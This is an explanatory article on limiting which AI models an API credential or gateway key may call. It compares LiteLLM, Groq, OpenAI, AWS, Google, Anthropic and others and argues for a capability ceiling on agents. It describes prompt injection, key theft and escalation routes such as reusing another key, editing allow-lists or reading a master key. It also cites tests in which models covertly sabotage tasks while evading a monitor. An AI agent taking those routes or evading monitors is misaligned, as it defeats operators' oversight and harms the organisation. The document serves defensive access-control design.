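# Restricting which AI models an API credential may call

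## Keys, gateways and agents

Companies that develop AI models let other people's programs use them through an application programming interface (API). Each request includes an API credential, or key, which is a secret string that proves the program may use the service. By default, one key can often call every model available to the organisation's account, from the cheapest to the most capable. Some organisations restrict this by giving each key an allow-list of models it may call and refusing requests for any others.

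Restricting which models a credential may call matters most for agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions in a loop, calling tools and other models. If an outsider hijacks an agent, or the agent starts to pursue something its operator did not want, it could probably do more damage with a stronger model than with the modest one its operator assigned. Whether an allow-list keeps the agent from using a stronger model depends on what a key is, which server checks it, and how the agent tries to reach that model.

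Suppose a company offers its staff and software four models through one server: a small, a medium and a large model, and a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) that only a few researchers may use. One of the company's programs is an agent that sorts incoming support email into billing, faults or refunds. The small model does this well enough, so the agent doesn't need the other three.

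### What a request contains

To sort one message, the email agent sends something like this:

```
POST /v1/completions
Host: models.company.example
Authorization: Bearer sk-email-agent-7f3a
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "model": "small",
  "prompt": "Billing, fault or refund? 'You charged me twice in May.'"
}
```

The first two lines give the address. The "Authorization" line carries the key, the "model" field names the model, and the "prompt" field holds the text for the model to work on. These basic parts are much the same everywhere, though real services vary in the details. Anthropic's *API overview*, for example, also lists a required header for the API version when calling the Claude models. Because the caller writes the model name, replacing "small" with "frontier" takes a one-word edit, and the request will go through unless some server compares that word with what the key permits.

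*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder does not have to prove anything else about itself. A thief who copies the email agent's key therefore has exactly the agent's powers, and a server that looks only at the key cannot tell the two apart. Any limit attached to the key also applies to the thief.

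Providers offer several ways to make a stolen key less useful. Anthropic's *Authentication* says the creator of a key can set it to expire, with presets from three hours to 30 days, or never to expire. An organisation can also restrict the network addresses from which its keys work. Instead of using a fixed key, a program running on a cloud platform can exchange its existing identity there for a short-lived token, though Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier in that process can undo the benefit. An organisation that knows a key has been stolen can revoke it. OpenAI's *API Overview* says revocation takes effect in a few seconds, while most other changes to a key can take 15 minutes or more. These measures limit when and where a stolen key works, but not which models it can call.

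### Projects, workspaces and organisations

At OpenAI, an organisation is the top-level account. It contains projects, and each project has its own keys. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, a new key that belongs to a user gets full permissions unless its creator picks a narrower setting. The narrower settings limit which operations the key may perform, such as reading or writing a particular type of resource. A request succeeds only if both the key and the user's role in the project grant the needed permission.

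Administrators restrict models one level higher, at the project. They can give a project either an allow-list or a block-list (which permits every model not on it), as OpenAI's *Model, tool, and data controls with Terraform* explains. Two programs in the same project therefore have access to the same models, even if each has its own key. To restrict its email agent to the small model this way, a company would put the agent in its own project. This is feasible because an organisation can create 2,000 projects by default, but someone has to set up and maintain each one.

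Anthropic's counterpart to the project is the workspace. According to the company's *Workspaces*, every request runs in exactly one workspace and can reach only that workspace's files and other resources. Some keys belong permanently to one workspace. Others work in any workspace their owner can access, and the caller names the workspace in each request. Administrators can cap a workspace's monthly spending and its rate of calls to each model.

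### What a gateway adds

Many organisations put their own server, called a gateway, between their programs and the models. Anthropic describes how this works for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code sends the developer's request to the gateway with a credential that the gateway issued. The gateway authenticates the developer, applies any access and budget rules the organisation has set, and forwards the request to the provider with a different credential, which the organisation holds. The provider can be Anthropic or a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock.

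So there are two kinds of key. The provider key comes from the model's provider and usually works for every model the account can use. The gateway keeps this key and issues callers virtual keys instead, each with its own limits. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, part of the manual for an open-source gateway, describes how an administrator creates a virtual key by sending the gateway a request that contains a list of models. The gateway returns a new key with that list attached, and its database stores the list with the key's expiry date and spending so far.

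In the example, the administrator issues the email agent a virtual key whose model list contains only "small". For each request, the gateway looks up the key and checks the requested model against that list and any lists that apply to the agent's team or owner. If the model is allowed, the gateway swaps in the provider key and forwards the request. It refuses a request for "frontier", which never reaches the provider. Jones and Hardt's standard distinguishes this kind of refusal from a failure to authenticate. An expired or invalid token gets error code 401, while a valid token without sufficient privileges gets 403.

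Because of the swap, every request reaches the provider under the same provider key, which gives access to all four models. The provider has no list for the email agent and ordinarily can't reliably tell that the agent sent the request. LiteLLM can add a fingerprint of the virtual key to outgoing requests, but the setting is off by default and some providers' interfaces drop the field. Only the gateway enforces the agent's restriction. A stolen virtual key doesn't work at the provider's own address, but someone who steals the provider key can call the provider directly and bypass the gateway's lists, unless the provider imposes its own limits.

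### How an agent becomes compromised

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as AI models that act on computer systems for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. In their example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and summarize them in a text file. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves messages, writes the summary and saves it, with the model choosing each step based on the previous result.

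How freely the model can choose *another* model depends on how the operator built the agent. In a simple design, ordinary code fills in the word "small" and the model cannot influence it. But many agents can run commands or start further agents, which lets them write their own requests. They can often get the key too. Anthropic's client software, for example, reads it from an environment variable, a setting that other programs in the same session can normally read.

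One way to hijack an agent is to hide instructions in something it will read, a technique called prompt injection. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening system to approve it for interview. This works because current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC doubts that anyone can fully remove the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the centre sees a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with real authority that somebody without authority can trick into using it. The centre advises making such attacks less likely and limiting their effects.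 The email agent is badly exposed because its whole job is to read messages from strangers. An allow-list helps limit the effects of an attack but does not make the agent harder to fool.

Christodorescu and colleagues add that filtering out instructions is not a simple fix, because agents are supposed to pick up instructions as they work. An agent learns how to use a tool by reading its documentation, and an agent summarising one bug report may sensibly follow a link to another. Harmful instructions arrive the same way as helpful ones, and the agent often can't easily tell where an instruction came from.

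Someone who steals the key may not need the agent at all. Anyone who visits a webpage can read a key that a developer has left in its code, which is why Anthropic tells developers to keep keys on their own servers. An attacker can also get a key through an agent. Christodorescu and colleagues collect attacks on real agents, including one in which the coding agent Devin leaked secrets. Intruders are known to have used stolen keys.

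The remaining possibility is that an agent calls a model its operator didn't intend, without any outsider's involvement. Operators tend to give agents vague instructions and rely on them to fill the gaps. An agent told to sort email as accurately as possible might find that the small model handles long complaints poorly, and try the large one. That would be a mild case of unwanted behavior. It would be worse if an agent tried to use the frontier model for a purpose its operator never set.

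In all these cases, the gateway receives much the same thing: a valid key and a well-formed request for a model that the job does not require. Working out who or what is behind the request is hard, but the gateway can refuse it without doing so.

### Three kinds of escalation

Security engineers use "escalation" for any gain in privileges beyond those granted, and the word can cover very different events when it is applied to models and keys.

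**Calling a stronger model with the same key.** In the simplest form of model escalation, the compromised email agent keeps its own key but requests "frontier" instead of "small". The gateway rejects the call because "frontier" is not on the key's allow-list.

**Obtaining another key.** Suppose the email agent finds a researcher's virtual key in a shared file. If it sends the same request with that key, the gateway checks the researcher's list, finds "frontier" on it, and allows the request, however short the agent's own list is. Short lists on everyone else's keys would reduce what the agent could gain this way, but keeping keys where the agent cannot read them prevents it from using them at all.

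**Gaining rights to change the list.** Anyone who gains the right to edit allow-lists can add "frontier" to the agent's list and then make a call that the list permits. Providers give this right to separate credentials. OpenAI's setup for a project's model list uses an Admin API key. According to Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key*, only members with the admin role can create such keys, and each one made in the Claude Console has full access to the administrative functions that accept these keys.

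A key restricted to certain models may still be able to manage other keys. In LiteLLM, the model list belongs to the key, but the key's power to manage other keys comes from the role of the user who owns it. If an administrator issues the email agent's key and records themselves as its owner, the key can call only the small model but can also create and edit keys. An agent that discovered this could extend its own model list. Anyone who checked only that list would wrongly conclude that the key was tightly restricted. The administrator can prevent this by leaving the key without an owner or by using another setting to limit which gateway functions it may use.

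### Three older principles

Computer security's terms for these problems date from the mid-1970s, when researchers were working out how several people could safely share one machine. Three design principles from that period apply to model access with little change.

*Least privilege* means that every program should have only the privileges its job requires. The email agent's job requires the small model, so its key should list that model and no others. This limits the damage if something goes wrong.

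*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. A gateway fails this test if it checks the model name on only some kinds of request, or if it keeps using a cached approval after an administrator has removed the model from the allowed list.

*Fail-safe defaults* means denying access unless a rule permits it. An allow-list follows this principle, unlike a block-list. When the company adds a fifth model, an allow-list keeps the email agent from calling it until somebody decides otherwise, while a block-list lets the agent call it the same day. An administrator's omissions are also easier to notice with an allow-list, because a missing entry breaks a program and its owner complains, whereas one missing from a block-list grants access that perhaps nobody notices. Products do not always follow the principle, even when they offer allow-lists. LiteLLM's *How Key-Based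 Auth Works* explains that an empty model list on a key imposes no restriction at that level, so a key with a blank list can call any model the other rules allow.

Least privilege is the hardest of these to apply to agents. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a conventional app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can state in advance what it needs, whereas an agent's needs depend on a task that the user may change from one sentence to the next. In their example, a browser agent must post a comment on one issue in a code repository and then, on the next instruction, summarise the issue. The two tasks need different permissions, and nobody could have specified either set before the user gave the instructions. The email agent avoids this difficulty because it has one task. A general-purpose coding assistant may fix a spelling mistake in the morning and redesign a database in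 the afternoon, so the shortest list of models that lets it work may well include the large one.

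## How a gateway decides whether a key may call a model

Before it forwards anything to a provider, a gateway has to turn a key and a model name into a yes or a no. Products differ in the details, but most follow something close to this order:

```
1. Look up the key.           Unknown or expired: refuse (401).
2. Translate the model name.  An alias becomes a specific model.
3. Expand each list.          Groups and wildcards become model names.
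4. Combine the lists.         Every level must permit the model.
5. Refuse (403), or swap in the provider key and forward.
```

A hijacked email agent still has a valid key, so it passes the first step. The middle three steps determine whether it can call a stronger model, and administrators can easily misread their own settings for those steps.

### What the name in the request stands for

The name in a request's "model" field is often a label that the gateway maps to an actual model. In LiteLLM's *How Model Access Works*, an administrator gives OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol the public name "my-custom-model", and the same entry also specifies where the gateway can find the provider key. Callers use the public name and don't need to know which model is behind it. The list of models a key may call also contains public names, so if somebody later points "small" at a stronger model, every key that lists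 "small" gets the stronger model without any change to its list.

Gateways differ in which model name they check. Openlayer's manual page, *Model access*, describes a gateway that checks the name the client asked for. Routing rules may rewrite that name afterwards, and the gateway does not check the result. Vercel's *AI Gateway Model Allowlist* describes a gateway that, for what Vercel calls virtual models, first works out which underlying model the name refers to, then looks for that model on the list. Openlayer's order lets an administrator move traffic to a different model without changing anyone's permissions, while Vercel's gives better protection against a careless or hostile change to an alias.

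The model an alias selects can also depend on the platform. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, "opus" in Claude Code means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosted models. An allow-list can also change which model an alias selects. If the list contains only "sonnet" and "claude-opus-4-6", a user of Anthropic's API who asks for "opus" gets Opus 4.6, the newest permitted version, and a notice about the substitution. Many gateways would return an error instead.

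### Groups and wildcards

Most systems offer shortcuts so that administrators don't have to type every model name into every key's list. A LiteLLM list can contain plain names, wildcard patterns such as `openai/*`, a few reserved words, and access groups. An access group is a label for several models, and the gateway looks up which models it covers each time a request arrives. In an example from LiteLLM's *Model Access Groups*, an administrator creates a key that lists only the group "production-models" and later adds gemini-3.8-flash to the group. The key can then call that model without being edited.

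Groups make large installations manageable, but with them a key's record alone doesn't show which models the key can call. Anyone who adds "frontier" to a group on the email agent's key also gives that agent access to the frontier model, perhaps while meaning to give it only to some other program. LiteLLM's *Access Groups* describes a broader type of group that bundles models with tools and other agents. Removing a model from such a group removes it from every attached key and team at once, which would help in an emergency.

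Wildcard rules vary by product. In LiteLLM's example, the group "default-models" contains `openai/*` and the group "restricted-models" contains `openai/o1-*`. A key with only the default group cannot call o1-mini, even though that name also matches `openai/*`. Openlayer supports an asterisk only at the end of a name and otherwise requires an exact match, including capital letters. Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* rules out wildcards for models, so administrators must name each one, and a policy can hold at most 500 values.

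Adding an entry to Claude Code's model allow-list can reduce the number of models users may select. The entry "sonnet" permits every Sonnet model, but if an administrator adds "claude-sonnet-4-5" to the same list, the specific entry disables the general one, and users can select only versions that match the specific entry.

### Combining the levels

An organisation, a team and a key can each have an allow-list or a block-list, and a level with neither usually permits everything. The effective list contains the models that a key can really call once the gateway has combined these rules:

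**effective list = organisation ∩ team ∩ key**

The symbol ∩ means intersection: a model stays in only if every level permits it. If one level starts with a permitted set and another blocks some of its members, the formula becomes:

**effective list = permitted set − block-list**

Novita AI, a company that hosts models, offers two settings for each key. "Selected models only" lets the key call the models an administrator picked, as long as the team also has access to them. "All enabled models" lets the key call all the team's models, including any added later, except those specifically excluded.

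Under these formulas, an extra level can remove models but never add any. The order of the checks doesn't affect the decision, though it can affect which level appears in the error message.

Suppose the company with the email agent sets its rules like this:

| Level | small | medium | large | frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Support team | yes | yes | no | no |
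| Email agent's key | yes | no | no | no |
| **Effective list** | **yes** | **no** | **no** | **no** |

The organisation has to permit "frontier" because its researchers use it.

In a routine request, the agent asks the model "small" to classify a complaint about a double charge. The gateway looks up the key, checks that all three levels permit "small", and forwards the request. It then returns the model's answer, "billing", to the agent.

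Then a malicious email tricks the agent into requesting "frontier". The key is still valid and the organisation's rule permits the model, but the support team's list does not, so the gateway returns a 403 error and sends nothing to the provider. If someone had added "frontier" to the team's list by mistake, the key's own list would still have blocked the call. The agent has less protection against a request for "medium", because only the key's list forbids it and no other check would catch a mistake there.

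### Blank lists and mismatched lists

LiteLLM broadly follows the intersection formula, with some exceptions. A single asterisk or the reserved word `all-proxy-models` lifts the restriction at that level, as does an empty list. If the administrator forgot to fill in the email agent's list, the agent could call both of the team's models, "small" and "medium". If the key also had no team, it could call all four models unless its owner's personal list excluded some.

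A key that doesn't belong to a team can call only the models that both its own list and its owner's list allow. A team key is restricted by its own list, the team's list and any limit on that team member, but the owner's personal list doesn't apply. A developer whose personal list contains only "small" could therefore use "large" through a team key, if the team and the key allow it. LiteLLM also has a reserved word, `no-default-models`, that blocks a user's requests unless they go through a team. Administrators can apply it automatically to people who join through the company's single sign-on, who might otherwise create keys for themselves that can call every model.

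A key and its team can have lists with no models in common. In LiteLLM's example, a key lists only gpt-6.1-sol and its team lists only azure-gpt-3.5, so the key can call neither. This mistake is fairly harmless because the program stops working and somebody will notice.

But an access group can add a grant that the formula does not predict. If an administrator attaches a group to the key, and the group authorises that key or its team, the key can call the group's models even when the team's own list omits them. The rule then looks roughly like this, where ∪ (union) means that a model needs to appear in only one of the sets:

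**effective list = (team ∩ key) ∪ models granted by the group**

Any limit on the individual team member still applies. An auditor who reads only the team lists would miss such a grant.

Other products treat an empty list differently. Novita AI's "Selected models only" mode requires the administrator to choose at least one model. In Claude Code, an empty list blocks every model a user might select by name, but the Default option still works. When a Vercel team turns on its allow-list, the gateway fills it with every model currently available so that nothing breaks, and the list restricts nothing until an owner removes models.

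### Keys with no list

Some credentials have no model allow-list. One is LiteLLM's master key, which administrators use to run the gateway and which identifies its holder as an administrator. Budgets and some other checks can still apply to it. The examples in LiteLLM's manual include the master key in the commands that create virtual keys, so it may well end up in setup scripts and terminal histories. A compromised agent that can read those files could use the master key to call models that its own key doesn't allow.

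Vercel lets team owners create a key that is exempt from all the team's restrictions, including the model list. The documentation recommends setting an expiry date so that the exemption does not outlast the work that required it, and its sample key, named "escape-hatch", expires after seven days. Exceptions like this are probably unavoidable in a large company, but each exempt key is much more useful to an intruder than a restricted one.

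### Lists that belong to a project

ngrok, another gateway vendor, attaches rules to individual keys as LiteLLM does, and those rules can restrict which providers a key uses as well as which models. Large providers more often attach the list to a project or an account, so that all the keys inside share it.

Groq's *Model Permissions* describes how Groq, which hosts models for developers, checks each request against the organisation's rule and then the project's. Either level can use an allow-list or a block-list. A project can only narrow what the organisation permits, and the restrictions apply to every key in the project.

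Groq works through six combinations. Three of them leave a project with the same two Llama models:

- The organisation allows those two and gpt-oss-120b, and the project allows just the two.
- The organisation allows the same three models, and the project blocks gpt-oss-120b.
- The organisation blocks gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and the project allows just the two.

These arrangements have the same effect until the organisation permits another model. Of the three projects, only the one that uses a block-list then gains access to it.

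Groq lets only owners edit the organisation's rule, but members with the Developer role can edit a project's rule. The developer who builds the email agent could therefore widen its list of allowed models up to the organisation's limit. This is convenient, but an agent working with the developer's own account might be able to do the same.

OpenAI's model lists also belong to projects. The API key record in OpenAI's *Projects* includes the key's owner, expiry date and time of last use, but has no field for models. A project's list can include only models the organisation can already access.

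Companies can manage these settings with Terraform, a tool that reads the desired settings from a file and applies them. According to OpenAI, deleting the file's section on model permissions makes Terraform delete the permissions themselves, but deleting the section on hosted tools or data retention leaves those settings in force. An engineer tidying up the file could accidentally remove the email agent's restriction, although Terraform shows its planned deletions to anyone who reviews them first.

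According to OpenAI's *Admin APIs*, an Admin API key can change a project's model list but cannot call a model. A thief would therefore need both an Admin key to add the frontier model and an ordinary key to use it. An agent that already holds an ordinary key would need only the Admin key.

Google Cloud attaches its policy to an organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. The policy applies to everybody there and cannot single out one user. An administrator can allow actions separately, for example by letting people send requests to a model but not train a modified version of it. When Google merges policies from several levels, an explicit denial overrides an explicit permission, so a project cannot allow a model that its folder denies.

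The major exception is that a Google project's policy can override all its parent policies, in which case the project's permission applies. No Groq project can loosen its organisation's rule, but a Google organisation's rule is binding only if the organisation also controls who can write policies for its projects.

### Amazon's double negative

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several companies through a service called Bedrock. Its customers can restrict access with the same policy language they use for databases and file storage. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* gives a policy that denies every model *except* those from Anthropic and Amazon. A version for the email agent's account would look roughly like this:

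```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
  "NotResource": "arn:aws:bedrock:*::foundation-model/small"
}
```

"NotResource" means "anything other than this", so the policy denies calls to every model except "small". It does not grant permission to call "small", which requires a separate policy. The explicit denial is useful because in AWS it overrides any permission. If someone later grants the agent access to all of Bedrock by mistake, the agent can still call only "small".

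A company can attach this kind of policy to one account or a group of accounts to restrict the identities in them. To restrict a single program, the company uses a policy for that program's own identity, which is the nearest AWS equivalent to a list of models on a key. AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* includes a policy that denies a user access to a particular model. A third type of policy controls the use of the private network connection between a company's machines and Bedrock. AWS warns that when the caller's identity comes from outside the account, only the network policy applies.

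Unlike a blank LiteLLM list, AWS blocks a program that nobody has configured from calling any model. AWS's advice on Bedrock errors explains that an identity without the necessary permission gets an "AccessDeniedException". The policies must also specify the right operations. The sample in *Implementing least privilege access* names two, whereas AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* uses an asterisk to cover every Bedrock operation.

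### Checking at deployment

Microsoft Foundry makes its check earlier than any of these systems. Before a program can call a model there, someone usually has to deploy the model, which means setting up a running copy or connection under the company's account. Microsoft provides ready-made policies that control which models developers may deploy, and it rejects requests to deploy unapproved models. Developers can still see those models in the catalogue.

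A deployment policy works well for keeping a model out of a company entirely. It does little for the company in the example, which has to deploy "frontier" for its researchers and needs another control to stop the email agent from calling that model.

### Roles that add up

Permissions for people often combine in a more generous way. Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, lets administrators enable models for the whole organisation and then grant some of them to custom roles. According to Anthropic's *Manage model access for your organization*, a member with several roles can use any model that at least one of those roles grants, as long as the organisation has enabled it:

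**effective list = organisation ∩ (role 1 ∪ role 2 ∪ ...)**

Suppose the support role grants Sonnet and a pilot project's role grants Opus. A member with both roles can use both models. Haiku, the smallest, is available to everyone, and administrators cannot disable it. Roles can also limit effort, the amount of computation a model may use on each response. A member with both roles gets the higher of the two limits.

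Union makes sense for people because they often have several responsibilities. An employee who joins a research project shouldn't lose access to the project's model because their support role omits it. However, union is less secure than intersection, which blocks a model that one list allows by mistake if another list omits it. Under union, any single role that allows the model grants access. To remove one member's access to a model, an administrator must check every role that person holds or disable the model for the whole organisation. Members with the standard User, Admin and Owner roles can use every model the organisation has enabled, because the limits apply only to custom roles.

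Openlayer intersects allow-lists on different targets, such as a key and a group of users, but takes the union of allow-lists on the same target. Adding a second, shorter allow-list to a key therefore doesn't restrict it further, because the longer list still permits every model on it. Openlayer refuses any request that matches a block-list, whatever the allow-lists permit.

Claude Code can also merge the lists of available models in the user, project and local settings, so adding an entry to any of them can allow another model. If the company has deployed a central list, only that list applies and developers cannot extend it.

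Claude Enterprise's model restrictions apply when a member of the organisation signs in or uses a personal API key. They don't apply to organisation service keys, because no individual user owns them. This is the biggest limitation of the controls for agents, since a service key would suit an unattended program like the email agent, and the restrictions wouldn't apply to it.

### The Claude Console

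Developers who buy API access directly from Anthropic manage their keys and workspaces in the Claude Console, which is separate from Claude Enterprise. As of 22 November 2026, Anthropic stated that "The Claude Console has no model restriction control." This seems to be a continuing omission. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list no such control among the changes from late September to 9 November, though they do list a restriction on network addresses, still in beta, under 5 November.

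The nearest substitute is a workspace's rate limit for each model, which Anthropic lets administrators set below the organisation's limit. A low limit on the most capable model would slow down a compromised agent and cap its spending, but the agent might need only a few calls.

Anthropic directs organisations without an Enterprise plan to the list of available models in Claude Code's settings. Claude Code applies that list only to its own sessions, so another program with the same API key could request any model available to the account. A company that wants the email agent's key to work for only one Claude model therefore needs a gateway, or a cloud platform such as Bedrock that can check which model a request names.

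### What the refused caller learns

A refusal should stop the call and help an honest developer fix the problem. Groq's 403 errors include a code that identifies which level blocked the model, either `model_permission_blocked_org` or `model_permission_blocked_project`. Groq checks the organisation level first, so if both levels block the model, the developer sees the organisation's error first. The message also includes the address of the settings page and the kind of administrator who can lift the block. A compromised agent would receive the same directions, but could use them only if it could act with an administrator's rights.

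LiteLLM's *Restrict Model Access* shows a more detailed refusal: its sample error for a team names the team and lists every model the team may use. The error also carries code 500, which normally means that a server has malfunctioned, so a security team that watched only for 403 errors would miss it. Refusals are worth monitoring because an email sorter that suddenly requests "frontier" has probably been hijacked or misconfigured.

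LiteLLM and Openlayer hide forbidden models from the list a caller can request. This keeps honest users from choosing a model that won't work, but it adds little security, since an agent can guess a well-known model's name.

Administrators may also need to shorten a list quickly. Groq applies changes immediately, and Openlayer applies a new block to the next request. Claude Enterprise takes up to about a minute. Vercel can take a couple of minutes and lets requests already in progress finish under the old rules. If an agent is misbehaving, revoking its key may be the better response, though this also stops its legitimate work.

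The systems compare as follows:

| System | Where the list attaches | What an empty or missing list means | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Key, team, user or team member | No restriction at that level | Administrators, and users whose role lets them manage keys |
| Novita AI | Key | "Selected" mode requires at least one model; the other mode permits all the team's models | Team owner or admin |
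| Groq | Organisation and project | No restriction at that level | Owners for the organisation; owners and developers for a project |
| OpenAI | Project | No project-level restriction | Holders of an Admin API key |
| Vercel | Team | Feature off: no restriction; when switched on, it starts with every current model | Team owners |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Identity, account, group of accounts or network connection | An identity without permission can call nothing; a missing organisation policy adds no limit | Whoever manages the relevant policies |
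| Google Cloud | Organisation, folder or project | All models and actions allowed | Whoever can set policies at that level |
| Microsoft (Foundry) | Subscription or resource group, at deployment | No policy limit on deployments | Owner or Resource Policy Contributor |
| Anthropic (Claude Enterprise) | Organisation and custom role | Every model starts enabled; Haiku always stays on | Owners, and members with the Identity & Access permission |
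| Anthropic (Claude Console) | Nowhere | No model restriction available | Nobody |

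## The case for a short list of models on every credential

Vendors give several reasons for putting a model list on a key. Novita AI suggests limiting production keys to stable models, blocking expensive models to avoid surprise bills, and limiting a contractor's key to the agreed models. Hivenet, which makes a router for AI models, adds a security reason. For example, if an intruder takes over a service that needs only an embedding model (which turns text into numbers for searching), they should not be able to use its key to call the chat model behind the same router.

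The same reasoning applies to agents, and it fits into four steps:

1. A compromised agent acts with its credential's authority. It can make any call the credential permits.
2. A more capable model adds to what the agent can do.
3. A refused call gives the agent none of the refused model's capability.
4. Therefore, through this credential, the agent can gain no more than the strongest model on its effective list can provide.

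That limit is the agent's capability ceiling.

### What the key lets the agent do

The first premise holds because a bearer key gives the same permissions to anyone or anything using it, including a hijacker, a thief or a misbehaving agent. If ordinary code fills in the model name, an agent may be unable to call every model its key permits, but an operator can rely on this only if the agent cannot change that code. *Securing your agent*, a guide from the mapping company TomTom for developers whose agents run in a web browser, warns that users can edit everything on the page, including the model name and any limits written there. It advises developers to route each request through their own server, which should ignore the requested model and substitute one they have chosen. The caller then has, in effect, an allow-list with one entry, although a request for a stronger model gets an answer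 from the usual one instead of an error.

A model list limits only the credential it is attached to. TomTom's agents use two credentials, one for the model and one for map services, so a list on the first does not limit the second. To work out what an agent could reach, a company has to consider every key the agent might be able to read, including other people's.

### How much a stronger model adds

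The second premise is a factual claim, and most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where an intruder would have obvious uses for a better model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long a hacking task a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that SC Media says only about 200 organisations could use, completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimates that each of those tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. Both models were limited to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task.

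AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In AISI's tests of earlier models with 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o from August 2024 averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 averaged 9.8. The model starts with access to the network, roughly as a hijacked agent inside a company would. However, the simulated network has no active defenders, which a real company may well have.

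These figures compare generations of models more than sizes, but they are still relevant to a company whose gateway offers both old and new models. A comparison within one generation is possible with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in three sizes in July 2026: Sol, the flagship, then Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with them, includes a test on 63 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a program or system to recover hidden text. OpenAI picked challenges that an earlier model usually failed. Sol scored 96.7%, Terra scored between Sol and the older GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

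Several other tests measure individual skills that an intruder might want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes two. In the Firefox 147 test, a model starts from known crashes in the browser and tries to build a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. In the OSS-Fuzz test, it must first find a flaw in fully patched open-source software. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, tests whether models can exploit real flaws that they have been shown. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports results on long attack scenarios. Vals AI (2026) ranks models on finding and patching security bugs.

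Another test concerns agents that misbehave without an outsider's help. Anthropic (2026) gave models an ordinary job and tested whether they could also do something harmful, such as installing a backdoor, without an automated monitor noticing. In the runs reported below, the monitor could not read the model's reasoning.

| Test | Task | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Build a working exploit | Claude Opus 5: 52.4% | Claude Mythos 5.1: 98.0% |
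| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw | Claude Opus 5: 79.4% | Claude Mythos 5.1: 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Take control of the program | Claude Opus 5: 4 targets | Claude Mythos 5.1: 17 targets |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw | Claude Opus 4.6: 15 successes | Claude Mythos Preview: 157 successes |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete a long attack scenario | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | GPT-6 Astra: 59% |
| CyberBench (Vals AI) | Find and patch bugs | GPT-6 Luna: 76.25% | GPT-6 Sol: 77.98% |
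| Covert side task (Anthropic) | Finish without being caught | Claude Haiku 5.5: 6% | Claude Opus 5.5: 49% |

The gap is wide for building exploits and for long sequences of actions, but almost disappears for finding bugs. Only the last two rows compare a small model with a larger one from the same generation. The larger model scores higher in both, by less than two points on finding and patching bugs and by 43 points on the covert task. Haiku 5.5 scored low on the covert task partly because it often declined to try.

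Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) gives a better idea of where weaker models get stuck. It tested nine models on 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and graded how far each one got. When Anthropic ran the benchmark, every model could trigger a bug. Escaping the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a bug in V8 from affecting anything else, was harder. GPT-5.5 got a step past that barrier on one bug and the other seven public models on none, while Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 18. Those results date from May. By September, Mythos 5.1 was producing full exploits in 222 of 410 runs on the same bugs.

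A stronger model adds nothing when a weak one can do the job. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a post by the blogger mtslive, quotes Anthropic's account of a flaw that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, then its smallest. A hijacker who only wants the email agent to forward customers' messages probably doesn't need "frontier" either. The smallest model in a family can still be dangerous, since OpenAI rates even Luna as High in cybersecurity, a level for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks.

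So the second premise is true for some tasks and false for others. It is true for some of the tasks a company would most want to prevent, such as an attack that spreads through its network. An agent might also benefit from passing only the hardest subtasks to a stronger model. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, outside testers obtained a few working exploits by combining Fable 5.1 with a weaker model. But the weaker model supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic expects models like it to do about as well alone.

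### What a refusal withholds

The third premise is the easiest to defend. Hivenet's router checks the key's list before routing a request, so a refused request never joins the queue, uses no capacity on the machines that run the models, and never reaches an outside provider. The stronger model never runs, so the agent gets no partial answer to exploit.

Permitted requests are more of a problem. If a local model is unavailable, Hivenet's router can fall back to an outside provider's model. It checks the key only for the model the caller named, so an agent could receive an answer from a model that its key does not list. The conclusion in step 4 therefore assumes that the gateway answers permitted requests only with permitted models.

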